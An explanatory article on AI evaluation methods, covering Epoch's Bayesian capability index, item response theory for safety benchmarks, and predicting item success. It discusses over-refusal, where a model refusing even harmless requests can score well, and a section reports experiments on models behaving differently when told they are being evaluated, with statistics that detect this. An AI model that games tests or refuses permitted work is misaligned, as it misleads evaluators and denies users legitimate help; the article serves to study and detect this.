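Least squares gives one best value for each number but doesn't directly measure how uncertain that value is. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) announced a new version of the ECI meant to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between AI models. A Bayesian model starts with a range of possible values for every unknown and gives more weight to combinations that make the observed scores more probable.

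The equation for the expected score stays the same, and Epoch AI assumes that actual scores vary around it according to a beta distribution, which is confined to the range between 0 and 1. The method estimates a separate noise level *s* for each benchmark from the data. If *s* is 10 percentage points, the typical deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. This suits benchmark scores better than constant noise, because a model expected to score 99% can't score much higher. The method also allows any capability or difficulty within very wide limits and doesn't assume that newer or larger models are better.

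A computer then draws thousands of combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes in proportion to their probability. For each draw, Epoch stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. A model's published score is its average over the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because their scores are fixed, and every other model's interval describes the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

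Uncertainty about the distance between the anchors has a larger effect on the scores of models far beyond them. If a draw makes the gap between the anchors 5% too small before rescaling, a model 24 points above GPT-5 scores about 1.3 points too high. The error shifts all models near that level by similar amounts, so it affects claims about progress more than the ranking of the top models.

A model needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% to receive a score. Once it qualifies, its results outside that range also count. The earlier rule accepted any four results, so a model could have qualified with four nearly perfect ones, which would show that it was strong but not how strong.

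Perfect scores are also a problem because the beta distribution excludes exactly 0 and 1, so Epoch replaces those values with 0.001 and 0.999. Tim H (2026) objects to this in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. For example, suppose a model's only result is 100% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a known noise level of 10 points. Replacing the score with 0.9999 instead of 0.999 would raise the model's most probable capability by about 2 points, or by about 6 with WeirdML's slope. In practice, other results would dilute the effect, but the leading models are the most likely to have perfect scores.

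### Whether the leaders can be told apart

In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 166 in Lee's comparison. Epoch AI warns that scores can shift even for models with no new results, because each update refits the whole table. The change to the Bayesian method moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

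With the new method, Epoch can estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another by counting the share of draws in which its capability is higher. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1. Astra and Opus 5.5 are not clearly distinguishable. If the uncertainty in their gap is roughly normal, 72% means Astra's lead is only about 0.6 standard deviations.

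Judging by intervals from the earlier method, Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over Astra probably reflects a real difference in capability as the index measures it. Epoch AI gave o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a much wider interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If Fable 5.2 and Astra both had intervals as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's, with independent and roughly normal errors, the probability that Fable 5.2 is more capable would be about 95%. With narrower intervals it would be higher. However, results for a model two days after its release may change as more testers run it.

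The 99% probability that Astra is ahead of Fable 5.1 is compatible with Artificial Analysis's tie between them at 53, and with Fable 5.1's lead in Epoch's own software index, because the three figures measure different things. The 99% concerns the general ability that best explains Epoch's collection of benchmarks, assuming the equation and its assumptions about noise are right. It is not the probability that Astra will do better on a buyer's task.

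### One number for many abilities

Every slope in the equation is positive, so a model with a higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. The index therefore can't represent one model being better at mathematics and another at software. It places both on a single scale and treats differences the scale doesn't capture as noise.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't capture everything a model can do. They used one because few people had tried combining such different benchmarks this way, and they wanted to see whether the simplest version would work. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, meant to measure broad ability rather than specific skills, and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. Some leaderboards have low effective dimensionality, which supports using one number for models that differ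 widely in size and quality.

People fit much less well on the same line. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the reverse pattern. In September 2026 researchers outside Epoch published a version with four abilities, which included people at nine levels of expertise as test-takers. Its formula replaces the single term α*C* with a weighted sum:

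*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *d*

Each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, each *a* is the benchmark's weight on that ability, and *d* sets the difficulty. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. The S-shaped curve then turns the sum into a score, with the level expected from guessing as the minimum.

The researchers named each of the four abilities based on the benchmarks that depended most on it: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks with tools, and older question-answering tests. The leading AI models ranked above every group of people on the science ability but below expert groups on puzzles, a difference that no single index could show.

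But the data were barely enough to estimate four abilities. Only 6% of the table was filled, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Repeated runs of the program gave different answers, so the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that a new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even with these assumptions, only six of ten runs agreed fully, while the other four placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently. No leading model had taken the benchmarks that most purely define the question-answering ability, so these models' positions on that ability came from the assumptions.

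The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a single ability. Some of this gain probably comes from including people as well as AI models, so it doesn't show how many abilities are needed to describe AI models alone. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software are a more modest solution. Each needs only two benchmarks in its field, and readers know in advance what it covers.

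### Reported scores and training for the benchmarks

Developers choose which results to publish, and they can choose the settings that gave the highest scores. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could bias the index. It runs many tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones.

These additions reduce the bias but do not remove it. Near an expected score of 50%, an extra 5 percentage points on a benchmark corresponds to about 1 point of capability at ARC-AGI's slope and 2.5 points at WeirdML's. Inflating one result in ten has little effect on the index. But if all of a new model's early results come from its developer and each is 5 percentage points too high, the capability estimate absorbs the full error, and its interval stays narrow because the results agree so well.

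Training aimed at the benchmarks has the same effect. Preparing a model for one benchmark produces a conspicuous residual on that benchmark, but preparing it for most of them affects the fit in the same way as greater capability. Epoch says that makers of openly available models seem to do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models trail the proprietary ones. The most direct remedy is to use private test questions that developers have never seen.

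### What a distance on the scale means

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. These distances depend on the choice of the logistic curve as well as on the data.

Suppose three models score 50%, 88% and 98% on a benchmark. Under the logistic curve, the two gaps between the models are equal, because the scores are about σ(0), σ(2) and σ(4). Under the cumulative normal distribution, another common S-shaped curve, the gaps are 1.18 and 0.92 units, so progress seems to slow down. The order of the models is the same under both curves. If each benchmark could have its own form of S-shaped curve, the scores would support that order but no particular spacing between the models.

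This affects claims about the speed of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 among reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Around the same time, benchmark makers began to produce many more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models were built to improve. These tests would weight the common scale towards those skills, which could explain part of the acceleration.

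Epoch's best reply is to compare its index with METR's time horizons. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizons to October 2024. The agreement is partial, because the acceleration in time horizons came six months later and was less than half as large, and because METR's tasks mostly test software skills. The comparison makes a real acceleration more plausible but leaves its size uncertain.

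Even if the index accurately measures the gap between two models, the gap may be different on other measures. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a linear trend on the index would be an exponential trend in the time horizon.

### Errors treated as independent

Epoch's equation has a separate noise term for each score and no term linking errors across benchmarks, so ten results for one model count as ten independent pieces of evidence about its capability. But a model trained heavily on code will beat its predicted score on most coding benchmarks, and a developer's favourable settings can raise several results.

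If ten equally informative benchmarks had errors with a correlation of 0.2, the benchmarks would be worth only 3.6 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of signals, and the correct intervals would be about 1.7 times as wide as the reported ones. If the same were true for both models in a comparison, a reported 99% probability that one is better would fall to 92%, and a reported 72% would fall to 64%. The 0.2 is only an illustration, but the patterns in the residuals suggest that the true correlation isn't zero.

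Estimating a separate noise level for each benchmark doesn't solve this, because it changes how much each result counts but doesn't account for correlated errors. Giving each model more than one ability score would help with specialised models, because the predictions could then reflect a strength in code. To check for errors from settings and developer reports, Epoch could refit the index without the developers' figures and see how far the top models move.

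### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis staff choose the weights as well as the benchmarks for the Intelligence Index. Anyone with the individual scores can recalculate the index, and a buyer who cares mostly about coding can change the weights.

The drawback is that the scale changes with the test set, as it did for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3, because harder benchmarks lowered the average. Epoch's method can adjust for this by assigning harder benchmarks a higher difficulty, as long as enough models have taken both the old and new tests. That makes its index better suited to comparisons over several years.

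The drawback is that the Epoch index's weights are harder to see, because they depend on each benchmark's slope and noise and on the model's own level. In the calculation for the two example benchmarks, ARC-AGI counts seven times as much as WeirdML for a model at 145, but a sixth as much for a model at 175. The positions of two models on the same list may therefore depend on largely different tests.

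The fitted weights also depend on which benchmarks Epoch chooses to include. It selected its 41 to be varied, widely used and economically valuable. If many of them test mathematics, the ability that best explains the scores will be skewed towards mathematics. A benchmark whose results differ from the majority's will then look noisy and lose weight, even if it is the only good test of some other skill. CoEval's weighting of judges has the same weakness.

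## Item-level studies of safety benchmarks

Epoch's equation assumes that a more capable model does better on every benchmark, apart from noise. Testers also average safety benchmarks, which check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, tells the truth or avoids stereotypes. The average measures a single trait only if models that do well on one test also tend to do well on the others, but for some pairs of tests, models that do well on one tend to do worse on the other.

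### The model that refuses everything

Harm-refusal benchmarks contain requests such as "write a phishing email" and give a point for each refusal. Over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and give a point for each answer. The table shows invented scores for four models and two ways of averaging them.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average, equal weights | Average of five harm-refusal benchmarks and one over-refusal benchmark |
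|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 83% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 17% |
| Refuses half at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Usually tells them apart | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and benchmarks for answering harmless ones get equal weight, a useless model and a dangerous one get the same score. With five benchmarks of the first kind and one of the second, the useless model scores higher than the only model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A plain average favors the useless model in this way whenever most of the benchmarks test refusal.

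The equally weighted average does measure something. If a model refuses a share *H* of harmful requests and a share *B* of harmless ones, its average is

(*H* + 1 − *B*)/2 = 1/2 + (*H* − *B*)/2

This depends only on how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, not on how readily it refuses in general. A user choosing a model needs to know both.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

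In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for such conflicts in the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. They removed unanswered items and those on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067 of the 5,255 items.

The study fitted the two-parameter formula of item response theory to each benchmark separately, which gave each model up to eight ability estimates. It then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with a valid score on every item. Factor analysis explains the correlations between benchmarks with a few unobserved factors and treats the remaining variation in each benchmark's scores as specific to that benchmark. A benchmark's loading on a factor measures how strongly its scores depend on that factor, and is negative if scores fall as the factor rises.

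One factor explained 47% of the variance in the ability estimates, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers chose three partly because the comparative fit index, which should be above 0.95 by convention, was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. Parallel analysis, which compares the factors with those of random data, also supported that choice.

Other checks were less clear. Another version of parallel analysis kept two factors, and a measure of absolute misfit did not meet its usual standard with any number of factors. The researchers also fitted all the items together, without first grouping them by benchmark. Adding a second dimension greatly improved predictions for held-out models, a third added about half as much improvement as the second, and a fourth added only a little. A criterion that penalises extra parameters preferred two dimensions. Fonseca Rivera and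 colleagues therefore treat "at least two" as the secure result.

| Benchmark | What earns a point | Items | Scoring method | Factor and sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 296 | Language model | Refusal strictness (+) |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | 438 | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness (+) |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | 676 | Language model | Refusal strictness (+) |
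| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | 1,318 | Language model | Refusal strictness (−) |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | 817 | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness (+) |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | 802 | Classifier | Truthfulness (+) |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | 520 | String matching | Contextual harm (+) |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests safely | 200 | String matching | Contextual harm (+) |

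Refusal strictness is the clearest of the three. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other and between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. Real models therefore differ in how readily they refuse requests in general, whether harmful or harmless. The formula for the ceiling on a composite of two benchmarks implies that no average of OR-Bench-Hard and either of the others can correlate above about 0.4 with both benchmarks in the average.

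The other two factors are harder to interpret because each includes only two benchmarks. Do-Not-Answer tests refusal, yet it shares a factor with TruthfulQA. AdvBench also tests plain refusal, so "contextual harm" is an odd name for the factor it shares with Health-ORSC. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by string matching, which typically means searching an answer for set phrases such as "I cannot". A model that refuses in unusual words could lose points on both. Their shared factor might partly reflect how refusals are worded, and rescoring both benchmarks with a language model would test this.

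The grouping also doesn't fully explain how the benchmarks correlate. The factors for refusal strictness and truthfulness correlate at only 0.01, but the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56. That correlation would be close to zero if each benchmark depended only on its own factor.

### Reversing a score before averaging

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well 25 items could reproduce the model rankings given by various benchmark averages. For the plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the rank correlation on held-out models was 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score meant refusing more harmless requests, the correlation rose to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the correlation for randomly chosen items from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any method of choosing items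 achieved.

The reversed average is easy to reproduce because its parts tend to rise and fall together, but it measures strictness, so a model that refuses everything would get the top score. The original average is closer to what a user wants, since it gives some credit for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It is harder to estimate because much of the variation between models cancels out. Ease of measurement is therefore a poor reason to choose between them. The researchers recommend reporting each ability separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

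### Predicting the full score from a few items

The researchers built a fixed test of 25 items for each factor, 75 items or 1.5% of the suite. They chose the items using three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest. For refusal strictness, the typical error was 0.047, compared with 0.062 for 25 random items. The error was 0.041 against 0.048 for truthfulness, and 0.065 against 0.067 for contextual harm, which is hardly an improvement. The rank correlations with the full results were 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm.

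An adaptive test is more accurate than random selection when it uses very few items. It estimates the model's ability after each response and then asks the question that is most informative at that level. About ten adaptively chosen items, or 1% to 3% of each benchmark, estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, and reproduced the rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage shrank as the tests got longer, and with 50 items random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks.

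Choosing items by their fitted discrimination is risky with so few models, because some estimates are high by chance. When the researchers fitted AdvBench separately on two halves of the models, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other. Shrinking extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found similar reductions in test length on six safety benchmarks. Adaptive tests reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with at most a fifth of the items wherever that correlation was attainable. On AIR-Bench 2024, they needed about six of the 5,694 items, a 99.9% reduction.

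They also argue that item response theory can separate models with nearly perfect scores. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile dialogues, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Differences at the top of this range rest on little evidence, because a model that scores 99.9% has failed one item and its position depends on that single response. On every benchmark, the estimates ranked models almost exactly as the raw scores did, with correlations of at least 0.97, so the method mostly widens the gaps between models at the top of the scale.

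### Safety or general capability

Safety benchmarks can also agree with one another because their scores follow general capability more than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely safety scores follow capability. The title is their term for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

The study standardised the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used the first principal component, which explained 70.8% of the variance, as each model's capability score. It then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

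| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Avoiding stereotypes when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when it does not | −0.37 |
| HarmBench, three kinds of jailbreak | Refusing despite prompts designed to defeat refusal | −0.28 to −0.43 |
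| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions | −0.67 |
| WMDP, three subjects | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the benchmarks largely follow capability. Sometimes the scoring formula itself mixes the two. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, is lower for better models. If a model always states confidence *c* and is right with probability *p*, its expected score in the two-outcome case is

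(*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term measures miscalibration. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time has a Brier score of 0.09, while one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time has a score of 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on the first term alone.

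A high correlation does not prove that a benchmark measures only capability. Companies that train larger models may also spend more on safety training, and even a perfect safety test would then correlate with capability. Comparing safety methods on one fixed model would avoid this problem, but Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule requiring this would last, because developers could still raise a popular score by making models more capable. A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good either, as they acknowledge, since a test that produced pure noise would have one. With 26 models, the estimates are also rough. A correlation of 0.40, their limit for "low", has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.7.

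### What BenchMIRT found

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), fitted a version of item response theory with several abilities to 100 open models' answers to more than 34,000 individual questions. The questions came from 16 benchmarks, six testing reasoning and ten testing safety, but the analysis did not use these labels. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. Repeating the analysis from scratch produced the same two dimensions each time.

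The table gives the correlations of selected benchmarks with the two dimensions. Ai2 reported negative correlations between the jailbreak benchmarks and the safety dimension, though it describes strong results on those benchmarks as a sign of safety. The direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary, so the axis is probably reversed, and the last column gives absolute values.

| Benchmark | Correlation with general reasoning | Size of correlation with safety |
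|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ is meant to measure social bias, but its scores mostly reflect reasoning ability. One question describes a grandfather and grandson booking a car, and a model that confuses who did what will get it wrong whether or not it is biased about age. Items within a single benchmark can also measure different things. Results on HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text reflected safety much less than results on its other items did, and results on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts reflected reasoning more than safety.

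These results, from a larger set of models, support several of Ren and colleagues' findings. WMDP scores still fall as capability rises, and jailbreak tests still measure something mostly separate from capability. The high figure for BBQ agrees with the earlier figure for its disambiguated half. BenchMIRT did not include TruthfulQA, and the eight benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* included no tests of general capability, so neither study shows how much of the "truthfulness" factor reflects general capability.

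Ai2 also used BenchMIRT to predict whether a model would answer a held-out question correctly. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that predicted each answer from the model's average success rate on that benchmark. The simpler method ignores question difficulty, so some of the gain may come from accounting for difficulty rather than from separating two abilities. The plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on held-out questions. All 100 models date from before April 2025. A different choice of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

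### Evidence for and against a general safety trait

Other studies differ on the number of dimensions, partly because they cover different behaviour. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found strong evidence of one dimension in MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. This result fits the close agreement between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but it covers only refusal.

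*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) gives more direct evidence for a general trait. It covers 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty and resistance to manipulation, and reports that they form one general factor. Capability or a grader's bias could also produce such a factor.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents and found no general factor. In a small group of models, those that did well on R-Judge, which tests whether a model can judge the safety of an agent's actions, had seemed to do badly on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse harmful tasks. The pattern disappeared in a panel of 18 models, which shows how easily a small panel can suggest a trade-off that isn't there. The first component explained 48.7% of the variance in the scores, but when the researchers used ranks instead, parallel analysis kept no factors. With only 18 models, this is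 weak evidence that no general factor exists.

### Models that behave differently in tests

All these analyses assume that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for departures from this assumption by telling models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item in some runs, and in others only to the model's weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

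One study used a person-fit statistic, which measures how surprising a model's pattern of responses is given its estimated ability. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones looks suspicious even if its total score is ordinary. With the threshold set to flag 10% of normal models, the statistic flagged 90% of runs where the model was cautious in one category and 97% of runs with a trigger. It flagged only 35% of runs where the model was cautious in every category, because a uniformly cautious model looks like a safer normal model.

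Comparing the model with its own past results on 40 items caught 84% of these uniform runs. Together, the two checks caught at least 94% of each type. This comparison works only if the model behaved normally on the earlier tests. If it recognised all of them as tests, the old scores contain the same error, and no shift will appear. The experiments also used models that followed a simple instruction, not ones trained to avoid detection.

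The same kind of record can show when a provider has changed the model behind an unchanged name. The researchers correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models from their answers to 500 items. One service's answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, while its answers normally varied on only 2%.

### One response per item

The researchers collected one response to each item, at the setting that should give the least randomness. When they did this again, the result for a typical service changed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items. The TruthfulQA judge compares texts for similarity and applies a cutoff, so a small change in wording can turn a pass into a fail.

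Variation of this size adds a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points to a model's score over all 817 TruthfulQA items, but about 7 points to a plain average over 25 items. The reported errors of the short tests don't include this variation, because those tests reused responses from the full run. Repeating the test would not remove a judge's consistent errors, and several judges may share them, as the panel experiments found.

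A single response is also weak evidence of what a persistent user can obtain. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a request 1% of the time, one attempt will almost always get a refusal, but someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the answer, if the attempts are independent.

### Rare and severe failures

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 requests. One gives ten mildly insulting answers, and the other gives one answer that would help someone make a biological weapon. Their pass rates are 99.0% and 99.9%, so the second model ranks higher. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed reduce results to pass or fail rates and ignore severity. Weighting failures by severity would help, but enough harmless answers can still outweigh one very severe failure in an average.

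Methods that select items to rank models drop any item that every model fails, even if the failure is dangerous. A short test is also likely to miss a rare failure. If one item in 1,000 would reveal it, a random selection of ten items has a 1% chance of including that item. Ai2 warns that someone could use item estimates to remove the most informative safety questions and create a test that an unsafe model would pass.

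A model with a perfect score may still fail on rare occasions. If it handles 1,000 independent, representative requests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That rate would mean 3,000 failures a day for a model that receives a million daily requests. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 requests without a failure, roughly 60 times as many as the eight benchmarks contain.

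## Prediction tests: learned representations against hand-chosen features

A short safety test can predict a model's full score because many other models have already answered the same questions. Buyers and safety teams often need to predict whether a model will get a new question right, which is harder. No model has answered that question, so nobody can estimate its difficulty or discrimination from results, and the prediction has to start from a description of the question.

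People who use hand-chosen features rate what each test question demands. For example, a logic puzzle might describe in four statements how five groups overlap and ask what follows about the first group and the last. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, suggest that such a puzzle might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds, on scales from 0 to 5 or more.

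A learned representation of the same puzzle is a list of unlabelled numbers. It can be a text embedding, which a language model computes from the wording so that similar texts get similar lists. A program can also compute the list from a record of which models solved the puzzle and which failed.

### How matrix factorisation learns its numbers

Suppose a table has a row for each model and a column for each item, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Matrix factorisation gives each model a short list of numbers, *u*, and each item a list of the same length, *v*. With two numbers in each list, the prediction is

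chance of a right answer = σ(*c* + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂)

where σ is the usual S-shaped curve and *c* is the model's general level of success. The program starts with random numbers, compares the predicted chances with the actual answers, and adjusts all the numbers in small steps to make the actual answers more probable.

For example, suppose two models have the lists (1, 2) and (2, −1), and *c* is −1 for both. On an item with the list (0.5, 1), the first model has an 82% chance of success and the second has a 27% chance. On an item with the list (1, −0.5), the chances are reversed, which a single ability score could not represent.

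The individual numbers have no fixed meaning. If we turn the axes by 90 degrees, every list (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*). The first model's list is now (−2, 1) and the first item's is (−1, 0.5). Their products still add up to 2.5, so the predicted chance is still 82%. The prediction stays the same for any angle, as long as we turn every model's and item's list together. If one number happened to track skill in mathematics and the other skill in reading, a 45-degree turn would give one number that combines the two skills and another that contrasts them, and these new numbers would fit the answers equally well.

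As with Epoch's index, stretching the scale doesn't change the predictions. In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) add constraints that rule out stretching but note that rotations and reflections remain possible. BenchMIRT's safety axis, which probably came out reversed, is an example of a reflection. Rotations and reflections don't change the distances between models, so a tester can still use the lists to find similar models.

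### Rating what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for what a question demands and one for how hard the answer is to guess. Eleven of the demand scales cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, quantitative reasoning and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two, volume and atypicality, can make a question harder without requiring more ability. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, and atypicality is how unusual the question is. The remaining scale, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, so a question with four options scores 75%.

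Each demand scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three example questions per level. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings.

Five people rated a sample of questions to check the rubrics. Their agreement index averaged 0.83 across the scales and met the usual standard of 0.70 on every one. They then reached a consensus by the Delphi method, in which raters revise their judgements over several rounds. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, but the paper calls this figure an agreement index in one place and a rank correlation in another. The difference matters because the rank correlation would be perfect even if GPT-4o rated every question one level above the consensus.

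Human agreement can't show that the levels are correct either, and Zhou and colleagues say that people's ratings are not a gold standard. They treat accurate prediction as further support for a rubric.

The researchers also use the ratings to estimate each AI model's ability on each scale. For each level of a scale, they keep only the questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher, and calculate the model's success rate. They fit an S-shaped curve to these rates, and the model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences.

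This model averaged 62% on the questions used for that curve. If a tester added 500 copies of the level-5 questions, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3. Unlike an ability from item response theory, it also doesn't depend on which other models took the test. Zhou and colleagues therefore call the scale absolute, though it does depend on the rubric and on the model that applies it. To fit the curve, the researchers also added a point at level 20, where they assume that success is zero, and that point carries half the weight.

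The profiles of 15 models suggest that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while training to reason at length mainly improves logical and quantitative reasoning and the ability to pick out relevant information. Such training also seems to improve understanding of other minds, though only about 300 questions tested that. The ratings also show that a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning was considerably demanding on most of the other scales, so its average score mixes several abilities.

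### Demand ratings against text

Zhou and colleagues then compared three ways to predict whether each of the 15 models would answer a question correctly. The first two used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. One took the 19 ratings as input. The other took a text embedding, which averages a fixed list of numbers for each word, so it ignores word order. For the third, they fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion parameters to predict success directly from the text.

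They measured discrimination and calibration. Discrimination here means how well the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones, not the slope of an item's curve. They measured it with AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, so an error of 0.04 means the predictions were off by about 4 percentage points.

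The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| Held-out questions | Demand ratings: AUROC | Demand ratings: calibration error | Word embedding: AUROC | Word embedding: calibration error | Fine-tuned model: AUROC | Fine-tuned model: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
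| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the fine-tuned model did, though they gave more accurate probabilities. They did separate them better when the researchers held out whole tasks or benchmarks. A model's average score, the usual summary, can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because it predicts the same chance of a right answer for every question.

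The word embedding did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.40 for GPT-4o. If the researchers pooled predictions from different held-out benchmarks, holding them out could explain part of this. Removing an easy benchmark lowers the average success rate in the remaining data, so a predictor with no useful information will predict a lower success rate for the easy benchmark than for a hard one.

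The ratings had a much smaller advantage for the most capable kind of model, which reasons at length before answering. On new benchmarks, their AUROC exceeded the fine-tuned model's by an average of 0.02 for the six models of this kind, compared with 0.08 for the other nine. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15, the ratings' AUROC was 0.710 and the fine-tuned model's was 0.704. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 answered 84% of all the questions correctly. The ratings' probabilities for o1 were still much better calibrated, with an error of 0.02 compared with 0.10.

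The comparison also used GPT-4o to apply a detailed rubric to every question for the hand-chosen features, while the competing methods used averaged word lists or a much smaller model. Some of the features' advantage may therefore come from GPT-4o's understanding of the text rather than from the scales. A fairer test would give the competing methods an embedding from a model as capable as GPT-4o, or ask GPT-4o directly how likely each model is to succeed.

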